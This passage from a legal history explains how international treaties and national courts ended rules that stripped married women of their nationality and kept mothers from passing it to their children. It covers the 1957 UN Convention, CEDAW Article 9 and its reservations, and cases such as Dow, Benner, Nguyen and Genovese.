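Australia objected for a different reason. The draft gave a foreign wife a right to her husband's nationality, but Australian law left every naturalisation to a minister's discretion. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1955), the Australian delegate counted eleven countries that gave foreign wives such a right and twenty-five that only offered them easier terms than other foreigners. She proposed that the draft require easier terms and let countries go further,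 and this became Article 3.

The General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions, debated the text in November 1955. Its report, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1955), records that some delegates thought the draft fell short of complete equality of the sexes, while others thought it already sacrificed family unity to equality. Supporters answered the second group that spouses did not need the same nationality to be a united family, and that family unity was better served when a wife chose her husband's nationality than when the law imposed it on her.

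The most important vote was on whether a wife could lose her nationality by doing nothing. The Netherlands proposed letting a state change a wife's nationality on marriage as long as she could keep her original one by giving notice. Under that rule, a woman who had never heard of the procedure or missed the deadline would lose her nationality. The committee rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. It then approved the preamble and the first three articles by 35 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions.

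Afghanistan, Turkey and the United States voted against the text, two of them partly because it offered women too little. Turkey called it a step backwards from its own law. Costa Rica, which abstained, made the same criticism in more detail in the United Nations' *Third Committee, 667th Meeting* (1955). Its delegate said that about fifteen countries already treated men and women equally, and that the Montevideo treaty had proclaimed equality in 1933. But she also estimated that a wife's nationality still changed automatically in about twenty-five countries, the ones the draft was meant for. Minerva Bernardino of the Dominican Republic, who had chaired the Commission, would also have preferred equal rights, and hoped the draft would be only a first step.

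A year later, the remaining disputes were over colonies, reservations (declarations by which a state excludes an article) and the International Court of Justice. Britain wanted a clause allowing it to consult its overseas territories before binding them, and said it could not sign without one. The committee refused, and voted 41 to none, with 21 abstentions, to open the treaty for signature. According to the United Nations' *Third Committee, 707th Meeting* (1956), the United States said it would not join because Article 3 gave foreign wives a privilege that foreign husbands lacked. American law had treated foreign husbands and wives alike since 1934.

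The United Nations General Assembly opened the *Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1957) for signature by a resolution of January 29, 1957. The final text included a clause on consulting territories, and Britain signed on the first day the convention was open for signature.

### What the Convention requires

The operative rules in the United Nations' *Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* (1958) take up three short articles.

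Under Article 1, a wife's nationality does not change automatically when she marries a foreigner, when the marriage ends or when her husband changes his nationality. Her own country may not take her nationality away because of the marriage, and her husband's country may not impose his on her.

Under Article 2, a husband's decision to acquire another nationality or renounce his own may not prevent his wife from keeping hers. The provision overlaps with Article 1, as Belgium complained during the drafting, but it removes any doubt about couples who begin with the same nationality and emigrate together.

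Article 3 lets a foreign wife acquire her husband's nationality at her request, through "specially privileged naturalization procedures". The state may limit this in the interests of national security or public policy. The article includes no equivalent for a foreign husband. The drafters said they did not mean to prevent states from giving husbands the same terms, but a state that refuses still complies.

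The Convention therefore concerns the wife's own nationality and gives a mother no right to pass it to her child. The three treaties compare as follows:

| May a state... | The Hague, 1930 | Montevideo, 1933 | UN Convention, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take away a woman's nationality because she marries a foreigner? | Yes, if she acquires his | Only if it treats men the same way | Not automatically |
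| naturalise foreign wives more easily than foreign husbands? | Yes | No | Yes, and it must offer wives privileged terms |
| let fathers but not mothers pass on nationality? | Yes | No | Yes |

### Results

The United Nations' *Convention on the Nationality of Married Women* came into force on August 11, 1958, ninety days after Sweden became the sixth state to ratify it. It now has 75 parties, according to the UN's official status list. States may not make reservations to Articles 1 and 2. British rule had earlier brought dependent nationality to much of the empire. In March 1958, Britain extended the treaty to more than thirty territories, and many of them, including Jamaica, Malta and Fiji, chose to remain bound by it after independence.

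It is harder to say how many laws the Convention changed. Several early parties, such as Canada and Israel, said their laws already met its terms. Greece, Haiti, Lebanon and the Philippines, whose laws conflicted with the draft, have never joined. The list of parties is also an imperfect guide to national law. India signed but never ratified, although its government considered its 1955 citizenship law compliant. The Convention probably did more to stop states from returning to dependent nationality than to make them give it up. It also established, for the states that joined, that a wife's silence could not count as consent to a change of nationality. In *Mackenzie*, the US Supreme Court had treated the decision to marry as sufficient consent.

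Britain, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have since withdrawn from the Convention. Britain gave notice in December 1981, two months after passing a nationality act that treated foreign husbands and wives equally. The timing suggests that Article 3's duty to favour wives had become an obstacle to equal treatment, much as Lefaucheux and the Americans had feared.

### Why children were left out

The delegates deliberately postponed the question of children's nationality, and the reasons they gave were largely tactical. Many governments had already been unwilling to accept equal treatment of spouses, and a text that also changed who became a national at birth would have met more resistance. Supporters told the Third Committee that a treaty on wives would not prejudice a later solution for children. The International Law Commission was also working on statelessness and dual nationality, including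 the position of children whose parents had different nationalities, so delegates could assume that someone else would deal with the question.

The argument from consent was also weaker for children. It is a good reason to let an adult woman keep her nationality, but a newborn cannot consent, and the principle does not determine which parent's nationality the child should receive. To settle that, the delegates would have needed the argument from equality, which many of their governments had just rejected. Letting either parent pass on nationality would also have produced more dual nationals when most states were trying to have fewer. No delegate gave this as the reason for leaving children out, but it would have made it harder to get governments to accept a broader treaty.

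Postponement left some children without their mother's nationality. In the example of a mother from state A and a father from state B, Article 1 ensures that the mother remains a national of A, but A can still refuse her child. Under dependent nationality, mother and child would usually both have had the father's nationality. Now she could keep her own while her child was a foreigner in her country. Governments that had defended the old rules as a way to protect family unity had a new reason to let mothers pass on nationality, but the UN did not adopt a treaty requiring this until the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, calls that convention a turning point. The 1957 Convention still does not require states to let mothers pass on nationality. Barbados joined it in 1979 and Jordan in 1992, and both comply with it while keeping nationality laws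 that favor fathers.

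## 1974 to 1985: mothers gain the right to pass on nationality

By 1975, a woman in West Germany, Italy, Britain or Japan could marry a foreigner without automatically losing her own nationality. But until the four countries changed their laws between 1974 and 1985, she usually could not pass it on by descent to children she had with him. Constitutional courts forced the change in West Germany and Italy, while the British and Japanese parliaments acted without a court ruling against the old law.

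| Country | When a married mother's nationality counted under the old rule | Either-parent rule in force | Children already born |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | If the child would otherwise be stateless (from 1964) | January 1, 1975 | Those born after March 31, 1953 could become German by declaration within three years |
| Italy | If the father was unknown or stateless, or his state's law did not give the child his nationality | 1983 | The court ruling reached births from January 1, 1948 |
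| Britain | Not at all for descent, though most children born in Britain were citizens by birthplace | January 1, 1983 | The new rule covered later births only |
| Japan | If the father was unknown or stateless | January 1, 1985 | Those under 20 could become Japanese by notification within three years |

### West Germany, 1974

West Germany still applied the father-only rule of 1913 to children born in marriage. From 1964 it made an exception for children who would otherwise be stateless, as the German Embassy Wellington's *Obtaining German citizenship* (2018) explains. In the earlier example of a mother from state A and a father from state B, such an exception gives the child A's nationality if the child does not get B's. The dispute in West Germany was therefore about whether a father-only rule was wrong even when it left nobody stateless.

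The Federal Administrative Court referred this question to the Federal Constitutional Court in 1971, and an administrative court in Frankfurt did the same. According to *Bericht und Antrag des Innenausschusses* (1974), a report by the Bundestag's interior committee, the government told the Constitutional Court that it considered the rule out of date. Both the government and the opposition CDU/CSU had introduced bills to replace it before the Court ruled.

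On May 21, 1974, the Court held that the rule violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1974* (1976), a survey of that year's case law, summarises its reasoning. The Court rejected as incompatible with democracy the older view that a state could define its own people largely as it liked, provided it did not act arbitrarily. State authority comes from the citizens, so state bodies cannot decide freely who the citizens are. A law that passes nationality through the family must respect the constitution's provisions on the equality of the sexes and the rights of parents.

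The Court rejected some lawyers' argument that the rule settled only the child's status and took nothing from the mother. It reasoned that a citizen, as part of the political community, has a legally relevant interest in her children belonging to it and enjoying its protection. In practice, the rule also weakened the parental rights of mothers living in West Germany with foreign children, because foreigners had fewer rights there than Germans did.

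The Court gave little weight to the traditional reasons for letting only one parent's nationality decide the child's. It found the drawbacks of dual nationality too slight to justify the rule, even allowing for the state's interest in undivided loyalty. It also observed that international law no longer applied the principle of family unity consistently. The argument from democracy supports descent through both parents, but not every way of widening access to nationality. In the same decision, the Court expressed constitutional doubts about basing nationality purely on birthplace.

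The Court also required parliament to give children born since April 1, 1953 a way to become German. From that date, the constitution's guarantee of sexual equality overrode older statutes. The opposition wanted to make these children German automatically, because many would never hear that they had a right to claim. The committee's majority preferred to require a declaration within three years. It worried that people abroad who did not want German nationality would not learn that they could refuse it, and might lose the nationality they already had. Either proposal would have harmed some families who did not hear about the change. Germany later introduced another declaration procedure, which *Wiedergutmachung im Staatsangehörigkeitsrecht* (Courtman and Tabbara, 2022) discusses.

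German law continued to favour mothers when parents were unmarried. A German woman's child was German at birth, but the committee offered an unmarried German man's child only a right to naturalisation after five years' residence. It reasoned that such children normally had social ties only to their mothers, and that a simple declaration would give nationality to children with no connection to Germany. The residence requirement addressed the concern about connection to Germany. The claim about social ties was a generalisation about fathers, and the Constitutional Court had not ruled on it.

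East Germany, which had inherited the same 1913 law, let mothers pass on nationality much earlier. According to *Staatsrecht DDR* (1984), an East German textbook, the 1949 constitution overrode the parts of the law that treated women unequally, so from the state's foundation a child needed only one citizen parent, of either sex, to be a citizen. Officials had to infer this from the constitution until an order of August 30, 1954 made it explicit.

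### Italy, 1975 and 1983

The Italian Constitutional Court dealt with wives' nationality first, in *Sentenza 87/1975* (1975), which arose from two cases. In one, Anna Maria Frigerio had sold a print to Wilma Boschetti on condition that it remain the property of Italian citizens. When Boschetti sued for delivery, Frigerio replied that Boschetti had married an Austrian and was no longer Italian. In the other, Loredana Melissari had married an Iranian and wanted to stay on the register of citizens.

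The government's lawyers relied on Article 29 of the constitution, which makes spouses equal but allows limits to protect family unity. The Court replied that the 1912 rule came from a view the constitution had rejected, that women were legally inferior and lacked full legal capacity. It also thought the rule could damage families, because a woman with a job reserved for citizens might decide not to marry, or end her marriage, to keep the job. The Court struck down the automatic loss of citizenship, and the following month parliament confirmed in its family law reform that wives could keep theirs.

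This left Italian women such as Anna Maria Pincella unable to pass on their nationality. Her son Ahmed was not Italian because his father was Moroccan. Her case reached the Italian Constitutional Court with two others, and the Court's *Sentenza 30/1983* (1983) extended the 1975 reasoning to children.

The Court pointed out that Italian law now accepted spouses with different nationalities, so it could not see how a child who had both would threaten family unity. Dual nationality was a more serious objection, since Italy had joined a 1963 European convention meant to reduce it. The Court accepted that dual nationality could cause real difficulties but held that equality came first, and that parliament had other ways to keep them tolerable.

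The Court reasoned that, strictly speaking, the state, not the parent, confers nationality, by law, on a child who meets the conditions. But it held, much as the German court had, that both parents have a legally relevant interest in their children belonging to the same political community as themselves. The father-only rule harmed the mother's position both in relation to the state and within the family, where she had the same duties towards the child as the father. The Court also found that the rule treated children unequally, because those with an Italian father and a foreign mother were citizens, while those with a foreign father and an Italian mother generally were not.

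Another case involved Giorgio Mori, whose Italian mother and Greek father were not married. Under the 1912 law, a foreign father who recognised a child after the mother had done so replaced the child's Italian nationality with his own. The Court struck down this rule as well. Because the parents were not married, the government could not even defend the rule by appealing to the unity of a marriage.

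Parliament adopted the either-parent rule in April 1983. According to the Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No 142 Year 2025* (2025), the new law also required a child with two nationalities to choose one within a year of reaching adulthood. Parliament dropped that requirement in 1992. The ruling itself applied from January 1, 1948, when the constitution took effect, so the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs treats people born to Italian mothers from that date as citizens from birth. Claims for earlier births depended on later litigation.

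### Britain, 1981

British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament, so the change there was political. Under the British Nationality Act 1948, citizenship by descent generally depended on the father, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *The Advocate General for Scotland (Appellant) v Romein (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2018).

The 1948 Act had let women keep their nationality when they married foreigners. Before that, according to the UK Supreme Court, the arguments against this reform had included keeping the law uniform across the Dominions and deterring some mixed marriages, which officials considered especially undesirable for women. A Commonwealth conference in 1947 removed the need for uniformity by agreeing that each country should legislate for its own citizenship. Parliament used that freedom to help wives but did not change the rules on descent.

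In February 1979, the Home Secretary agreed to use a discretionary power to register the young children of women born in the United Kingdom, so these mothers could apply for the nationality that fathers passed on automatically. The *British Nationality Act 1981* replaced this arrangement with a right. A child born abroad is a British citizen if the "father or mother" is a citizen, provided that parent is not a citizen by descent. The main exceptions to this limit are for parents working abroad in Crown service or for European Community institutions.

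The 1981 Act gave mothers an equal right but made the right narrower. Under the 1948 Act, a father who was a citizen by descent could still pass on citizenship in some cases, for instance by registering the birth at a British consulate, but the 1981 Act removed that route. The change was partly levelling down, which means curing unequal treatment by taking something away from those who had it, though it still left mothers better off than before. The Act also ended the rule that nearly everyone born in Britain automatically became a citizen. It required that a parent be a citizen or settled there, so descent mattered more than it had under the old law. Unmarried fathers could not pass on citizenship under the new rule until 2006.

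The Act took effect on January 1, 1983 and did not help people already born abroad to British mothers. Parliament first offered them a remedy in 2003, according to Irish Legal News' *Landmark Supreme Court decision overrules historic gender discrimination in British citizenship*.

### Japan, 1984

Japan's Nationality Act of 1950 made an exception to its father-only rule for children whose fathers were stateless or unknown. The exception did not help children whose fathers had a nationality but could not pass it on, including some children of Okinawan women and American servicemen stationed on the island.

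Under American law at the time, a citizen with a foreign spouse could pass citizenship to a child born abroad only after living in the United States for ten years, at least five of them after turning 14. A serviceman under 19 could not have met this condition, so his child was not American. The child was not Japanese either, because the father was neither unknown nor stateless.

Other children were stateless because their mother's American husband had gone home without divorcing her. If she later had a child with a Japanese man, Japanese law presumed that the absent husband was the father. The child therefore did not get Japanese nationality, and the United States had no reason to grant citizenship to another man's child. Correcting the record could be difficult if nobody knew where the husband was. These stateless children had Japanese mothers and were born and raised in Japan. Social workers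 in Okinawa helped make their situation a public issue in the late 1970s.

Children of Japanese mothers and American fathers challenged Japan's father-only rule, but the Tokyo District Court upheld it on March 30, 1981. The court considered the rule a reasonable way to prevent dual nationality, and thought that simplified naturalisation for Japanese women's children made the disadvantage acceptable.

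This reasoning doesn't fit the Okinawan cases, because a stateless child would not become a dual national by gaining Japanese nationality, and the Minister of Justice could refuse naturalisation. The German and Italian courts had also considered dual nationality, but they applied a stricter test. They asked whether its drawbacks were serious enough to justify unequal treatment, whereas the Tokyo court accepted the rule because it served a legitimate aim in a reasonable way.

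The Tokyo High Court dismissed an appeal in 1982 on a different ground. It reasoned that only the legislature could add a rule for mothers, even if the father-only rule was unconstitutional. The Italian court took the opposite view a few months later. It supplied the missing rule itself by declaring the 1912 law invalid to the extent that it did not include the children of Italian mothers.

The Japanese plaintiffs lost, but Japan soon made the change they wanted because of a treaty. Japan had signed the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) on July 17, 1980, and the father-only rule was incompatible with Article 9. The government chose to amend the law before ratifying the convention. Parliament passed the amendment in May 1984, the new law took effect on January 1, 1985, and Japan ratified on June 25, according to the United Nations' *Convention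 on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women*.

Under the amended law, a child is Japanese if either parent is Japanese when the child is born. Parliament dealt with dual nationality separately. People who had two nationalities from childhood had to choose one before turning 22, and a child born abroad with another nationality lost Japanese nationality unless the parents registered within three months that they wished to keep it. These rules are strict, but they apply equally to the children of Japanese mothers and fathers. That weakens the District Court's argument, because the rules serve the same aim.

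### Drafting Article 9

The UN's Commission on the Status of Women was still mostly debating the position of wives when it discussed the draft of Article 9 in September 1976. Paragraph 1 of the draft repeated the first two articles of the 1957 Convention on the Nationality of Married Women. Paragraph 2 concerned easier naturalisation for foreign wives, and an alternative version extended the same terms to foreign husbands.

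The UN Commission on the Status of Women's *Summary record of the 638th meeting* (1976) shows that delegates were divided much as they had been in the 1950s. Hungary, East Germany and Byelorussia wanted the original text. The East German delegate objected that the alternative dealt with men's rights, when the treaty was meant to protect women's. Sweden, Mexico and Indonesia preferred the alternative, which Mexico's delegate thought better reflected two decades of reform.

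Canada's delegate argued that preferential treatment for women was itself discrimination, and wanted paragraph 1 to refer to a "person" and a "spouse" instead of a woman and her husband. The United States wanted to delete both versions of paragraph 2. Its delegate said they conflicted with American law, had nothing to do with sex discrimination, and belonged in a separate treaty on immigration and nationality.

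Nobody at that meeting mentioned the nationality of children. But the text that the General Assembly adopted on December 18, 1979 no longer included the privilege for foreign wives, and its paragraph 2 was about children. The change resolved the American and Canadian objection to special treatment for wives and filled the gap that New Zealand's delegate had pointed out in 1953.

### What the two paragraphs require

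Article 9(1) gives women the same rights as men to acquire, change or keep a nationality. It keeps the 1957 Convention's protections for wives and forbids rules that automatically make a wife stateless. Its main addition is the general duty of equality, which also covers, for example, a single woman applying for naturalisation.

Article 9(2) of CEDAW gives women "equal rights with men with respect to the nationality of their children", a rule the 1957 Convention lacked. State A in the earlier example may no longer refuse the mother's child if it would have accepted the child of a father in the same position. The Montevideo treaty had implied the same rule, but only for the American states that joined it, while CEDAW now has 189 parties.

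The duty is comparative, so a state can comply by treating both parents generously or by restricting both. Britain's limit on descent beyond one generation born abroad is compatible with Article 9(2) because it applies to mothers and fathers alike. The article doesn't guarantee every child a nationality, and it doesn't protect fathers. West Germany's treatment of unmarried fathers in 1974 was compatible with its wording, since that treatment didn't disadvantage women.

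The CEDAW Committee, the independent experts who monitor the convention, has read Article 9 more broadly than its text. In General Recommendation 32 (2014), it stated that women's equal right to confer nationality also covers their spouses, whom Article 9 does not mention in this context. To support this reading, the Committee also relied on the convention's general provisions against discrimination.

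### Reservations to Article 9(2)

Many states joined CEDAW with a reservation to Article 9(2), which let them become parties while keeping a father-only rule. The United Nations collects the texts in *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW*. The shortest exclude the paragraph without giving a reason. Jordan and the Bahamas, for example, declared only that they did not consider themselves bound by it. Iraq and Malaysia excluded both paragraphs of Article 9, though Malaysia accepted the first in 1998.

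Governments usually made reservations because of a conflict with existing law. Kuwait said that Article 9(2) ran counter to its Nationality Act, under which a child's nationality follows the father's. Algeria described its law, including the exceptions for children of unknown or stateless fathers. Such a conflict explains why a government needed a reservation, but it is not a reason to keep the law.

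Religion was less prominent than one might expect. Brunei referred to the principles of Islam in a general statement covering all its reservations. Kuwait cited Islamic law for its reservation on family matters but cited only its Nationality Act for the one on children's nationality. When Bahrain revised its reservations in the 2010s, it tied those on other articles to Islamic law but gave no such explanation for keeping the one on Article 9(2).

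Egypt, which ratified in 1981, gave the fullest justification. It wanted to prevent children from acquiring two nationalities, which it said might harm their future, and it considered the father's nationality the most suitable. It denied that this was unequal, saying that a woman who married a foreigner customarily agreed that her children would take his nationality.

The argument about dual nationality is incomplete because an Egyptian father with a foreign wife passed on his nationality even if the child also received hers. More children were in that position as other countries began to let mothers pass on nationality. The argument from custom depends on inferring consent from marriage, as the US Supreme Court had done in *Mackenzie v. Hare*. But the rule applied whatever the mother wanted, so her agreement cannot justify it. If Egyptian women did generally agree, the law could have let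 them choose.

Other parties objected. Article 28(2) forbids reservations incompatible with the convention's object and purpose, and Mexico relied on it in January 1986 to object to Cyprus's reservation. According to *Cyprus CEDAW Reservations and Declarations*, Mexico had made essentially the same objection a year earlier to reservations by Mauritius on other articles. Mexico argued that such reservations would inevitably lead to discrimination, and that the state concerned had already accepted sexual equality in earlier human rights treaties. West Germany objected on similar grounds to Egypt's reservation when it ratified in 1985, eleven years after its own court had struck down a father-only rule.

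These objections had little practical effect. Mexico said its objection did not prevent the convention from applying between the two states, so Cyprus remained a party and kept its reservation. Objections also work poorly for this kind of treaty. If a state breaks a trade agreement, its partner can withhold something in return, but Mexico had nothing to gain by denying rights to women in Mexico.

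In General Recommendation 32, the CEDAW Committee took the same position as Mexico. It called reservations to Article 9 incompatible with the convention's object and purpose and therefore impermissible, and recommended that states withdraw them. The Committee linked father-only laws to statelessness, listing reasons a child may not get the father's nationality that were much like those in UNHCR's account. It also recommended that states allow dual nationality for the children of mixed marriages and remove naturalisation requirements that are harder for women to meet in practice.

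The reserving states can reasonably argue that they consented to the treaty only on stated terms, and a state is not normally bound by a treaty obligation it has refused. The 1957 Convention expressly banned reservations to its main articles, whereas CEDAW set a general test and did not list the articles it protects. The Committee's recommendations carry weight but do not bind states as a court's judgment would. The International Court of Justice could settle the question, but Egypt, Algeria, Kuwait, Bahrain and several others also entered reservations to the article that would let another party bring a case against them at the Court.

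The Committee has the better argument on whether the reservations meet the test in Article 28(2). The convention exists to end legal distinctions that disadvantage women, and these reservations preserve one that affects a child's residence, education and political rights. The effect of an invalid reservation is less clear. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide on reservations, the state is presumed to be bound without the reservation, unless it intended otherwise. A government that made its reservation a condition of joining could argue that it never intended to be bound without it.

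States have usually withdrawn these reservations after changing their laws. Cyprus promised when it joined in 1985 that its reservation would end once it amended the relevant law, and it withdrew the reservation on June 28, 2000. Egypt withdrew its reservation in 2008 and Algeria in 2009, both after reforms in favor of mothers. The Committee noted this trend in 2014, although some states still maintain their reservations.

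## 1990 to 2017: courts test the reasons for preferring one parent

A government could make a reservation to Article 9 of CEDAW, but not to its own constitution. In five important cases between 1992 and 2017, judges tested laws that preferred one parent. Four of the cases were brought under national constitutions and one under the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Decision | Parent the law preferred | Who complained | Result |
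|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana, 1992 | Father, if the parents were married | A mother | Rule struck down, 3 to 2 |
| Canada, 1997 | Father | A Canadian mother's son | Rule struck down |
| United States, 2001 | Mother, if the parents were unmarried | An American father and his son | Rule upheld, 5 to 4 |
| Malta, 2011 | Mother, if the parents were unmarried | A Maltese father's son | Rule violated the Convention |
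| United States, 2017 | Mother, if the parents were unmarried | An American father's son | Rule unconstitutional, but the son gained nothing |

Three of these laws preferred unmarried mothers. The governments defending them could not appeal to a husband's authority over his family, so they had to cite biology, family ties or the risk of statelessness.

### Botswana: *Attorney-General v. Dow*

Unity Dow, a Botswana lawyer, was married to an American who had lived in the country for nearly 14 years. They had one daughter before they married in 1984 and two more children afterwards. Only the eldest was a citizen, as the Botswana Court of Appeal explained in *Attorney-General v. Dow* (1992). Under the Citizenship Act, a child born in Botswana was a citizen if the father was one, and the mother's citizenship counted only if the parents were unmarried.

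The two younger children could stay only under their father's residence permit, which the authorities issued for no more than two years at a time. While one application was pending, they depended on three-month waivers. They could not claim the state bursaries that helped citizens pay for university. When the family returned from a holiday, immigration officers admitted Dow and her eldest daughter unconditionally and processed her husband and the other two children as foreigners.

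Dow won in the Botswana High Court in 1991 (*Dow v. Attorney-General*). The judge wrote that the time when women "were treated as chattels" was long past. The government appealed, admitting that the Act treated men and women differently but arguing that the Constitution allowed this. Section 3 guaranteed basic rights to everyone regardless of sex. Section 15 banned discriminatory laws, but its definition of "discriminatory" listed race, tribe, place of origin, political opinions, colour and creed, and left out sex. The government said the drafters had omitted sex on purpose, to preserve a society in which descent passed through men.

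Three of the five appeal judges disagreed. Judge President Amissah, who gave the lead judgment, read constitutional rights broadly and exceptions to them narrowly. The drafters had limited other rights only in express words, and he found it hard to believe that they had made such a large exception by leaving out one word. He treated the list as examples and pointed out that it did not mention disabled people either. He added that the government's reading would let Parliament take away women's right to vote.

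The two dissenters, Schreiner and Puckrin, thought that section 15 clearly permitted laws that discriminated by sex, according to the University of Melbourne's *Attorney-General v Dow*. They had a reasonable textual argument, since the drafters included sex in one list and omitted it from a similar list in the same chapter. The Constitution had also originally let only fathers pass citizenship to children born abroad. Amissah accepted that rule as a specific exception, but he observed that the same Constitution had made nearly everyone born in Botswana a citizen, whoever their parents were. If the drafters had wanted citizenship to follow the male line, they would have said so there. This is strong evidence against the government, because it means Parliament introduced the father-only rule for births in Botswana years after independence.

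The government also relied on public opinion, citing a law reform committee that had consulted people around the country in 1986. Amissah gave the committee's report little weight because it did not record how the committee had worded its questions, or whether anyone had told participants that the Constitution might forbid the rule. He held that, in any case, custom had to give way to the Constitution.

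The government's other aim was to prevent dual citizenship, which the Act did poorly. Dow's eldest daughter was a citizen of Botswana and presumably also of the United States. Amissah noted that children can also acquire a second nationality from their place of birth, whichever parent's nationality the law passes on. A state that wants to avoid dual citizenship can require the child to choose on reaching adulthood, as Japan had done in 1984 when it began to let mothers pass on their nationality.

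Finally, the government argued that Dow had no complaint of her own, because she had married knowing the rules and only her children were foreigners. The first point resembles the consent argument that defeated Ethel Mackenzie in 1915, but it failed here. Amissah answered the second by reasoning that a mother of young children has to live where they are allowed to live, so a power to expel them limited her own freedom of movement. This argument is narrower than that of the German and Italian courts, which had relied on a mother's interest in her children belonging to her political community, but it is harder to dismiss as sentiment.

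The Court struck down the rule on births in Botswana. It did not decide on the matching rule for births abroad, because none of Dow's children had been born there. When the government warned that the ruling would leave a gap in the law, Amissah replied that Parliament could fill it. Parliament adopted an either-parent rule in 1995.

### Canada: *Benner*

Mark Benner was born in the United States in 1962 to a Canadian mother and an American father. Canada let either parent pass on citizenship to children born abroad on or after February 15, 1977, but kept two procedures for people born earlier. Those with a Canadian father only had to register, while those with a Canadian mother had to apply, pass a security and criminal record check, and swear an oath. Benner applied in the late 1980s, and officials refused him because he was facing criminal charges.

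The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Benner in 1997, in *Mark Donald Benner v. Secretary of State of Canada, et al*. Canada's Charter allows the government to limit equality if it can justify the limit, partly by showing a rational connection between the measure and an important aim. The Court accepted that screening future citizens for danger and commitment to Canada was important. But it found no rational connection between that aim and the Canadian parent's sex, because there was no reason to think that the children of Canadian mothers were more dangerous than those of Canadian fathers.

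The government could have screened both groups or neither. The son of a Canadian father would not have faced the check, even with the same criminal charges. The Court also treated Benner as a victim of discrimination in his own right, not merely as someone defending his mother's rights. Ten years later, a Canadian citizenship official said that the department had been applying the decision ever since (openparliament.ca, 2007).

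### United States: *Nguyen v. INS*

The most careful defence by a court of treating mothers and fathers differently concerns children born abroad to unmarried Americans. Joseph Boulais, an American working for a company in Vietnam, had a son, Tuan Anh Nguyen, with a Vietnamese woman in 1969. After the relationship ended, Nguyen lived for a time with the family of Boulais's new girlfriend. He came to the United States shortly before he turned six, and Boulais raised him in Texas. In 1992, Nguyen pleaded guilty to two counts of sexual assault on a child, and the government later began proceedings to deport him. Boulais then obtained a court order, based on a DNA test, recognising him as the father of Nguyen, who was already 28.

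The order came ten years too late. An unmarried American father could pass on citizenship only if, before the child turned 18, the child became legitimate under local law, the father acknowledged paternity in writing under oath, or a court established paternity. An unmarried American mother did not have to meet any of these conditions.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2001) applied heightened scrutiny, its test for laws that distinguish by sex. The distinction must serve an important aim and be substantially related to achieving it. Justice Kennedy, writing for the five-judge majority, identified two aims.

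One aim was to make sure parent and child were biologically related. A mother proves this by giving birth, usually with witnesses and a hospital record. A father need not be present at the birth, and his presence would not prove that he was the father. Kennedy concluded that the law could require fathers to provide proof that mothers had already supplied. He considered a neutral rule requiring both to prove parenthood within 30 days a "hollow neutrality", since mothers would normally meet it without doing anything further.

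The other aim was to ensure that parent and child had an opportunity to form a real relationship, and through it a tie to the United States. A woman who gives birth knows that the child exists and has had contact with it, but a man may never learn of the pregnancy. Kennedy was thinking particularly of soldiers and travellers. In 1969, more than a million American military personnel were stationed abroad, and women made up only about 1% of the armed forces. In 1999, Americans made almost 25 million trips overseas. A DNA test could prove that one of these men was a father without showing that he had ever met his child.

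Kennedy also stressed that the law's requirements were minimal. A father had 18 years to satisfy any one of three conditions, and the easiest was a sworn statement. Congress could have investigated whether each father and child were actually close, but that would have been intrusive and hard to administer. In Kennedy's view, the distinction rested on a physical difference that exists at every birth, not on a stereotype.

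Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that another clause already required clear and convincing evidence of a blood relationship. She argued that the three conditions added little to that proof, and that a deadline made no sense when DNA tests work just as well years later.

Her main argument was that Congress could promote ties between parent and child through rules that applied to mothers and fathers alike. If it wanted them to have an opportunity to know each other, it could require that the parent had been present at the birth or had known of it. If it wanted an actual relationship, it could require regular contact over a period of time. Under the existing law, a father who attended the birth still had to take a further step, while a mother who lost contact with her child immediately afterwards did not. Contrary to the assumption behind the law, Nguyen's father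 had raised him, and Nguyen apparently had no relationship with his mother.

O'Connor also questioned whether Congress really had the majority's aims in mind. When the government proposed the rule before 1940, it explained that an unmarried mother was bound to support her child as its "natural guardian". The law therefore belonged to a tradition that made women responsible for children born outside marriage and excused men.

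The majority is right that giving birth is direct evidence of motherhood, and that a state may reasonably ask for some other evidence of fatherhood. But like the older argument about ease of administration, this is a reason to count the mother's nationality rather than the father's.

O'Connor has the better argument about relationships. Boulais would have passed a contact test and some mothers would fail it, so the test would not be hollow. Kennedy's best answer is that a consular officer can check a sworn statement much more easily than judge how close a father and child are. That is a good reason to offer formal acknowledgment as one way to qualify, but a weaker reason to refuse a man whose father brought him up in the United States. Kennedy considered the formal steps simple and thought it unfortunate that Boulais had not taken them. O'Connor replied that imposing only a minimal burden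 would not make a discriminatory law constitutional.

### Malta: *Genovese*

Ten years later, a European court considered a stricter version of the same preference. Ben Genovese was born in Scotland to an unmarried British mother and Maltese father. His father refused to acknowledge him even though scientific evidence and a court had confirmed his paternity, according to the University of Melbourne's *Genovese v. Malta*. His mother applied for Maltese citizenship for him, but the authorities refused because a child born outside marriage was eligible only if the mother was Maltese, as the Government of Malta's *Action plan submitted by Malta* (2017) explains. Genovese already had British nationality, so he was not at risk of statelessness, as Köhn notes in *ECHR and citizenship*.

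The European Convention contains no right to a nationality, and its ban on discrimination covers only matters that fall within the scope of another article. In *Genovese v. Malta* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found discrimination in connection with Article 8, which protects private and family life. According to the case digest *Genovese v Malta*, the court reasoned that citizenship affected Genovese's social identity enough to bring the case within Article 8. Malta did not have to grant citizenship by descent, but once it did, it had to do so without discrimination.

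The Court compared Genovese with other children of Maltese fathers and foreign mothers. Unlike them, he had unmarried parents, and a state needs weighty reasons to treat children differently on that ground, as the European Network on Statelessness explains in *Genovese v Malta*. Malta argued that motherhood is certain and fatherhood is not. The Court replied that science and legal proceedings had made fatherhood certain in this case.

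*Genovese* does not directly contradict *Nguyen*. Unmarried American fathers had three ways to meet the disputed condition, whereas the Maltese rule excluded the children of fathers in the same position, however strong the proof of paternity. Under *Genovese*, a state can respond to uncertainty about fathers by asking for evidence, but it cannot keep relying on that general uncertainty once the evidence exists.

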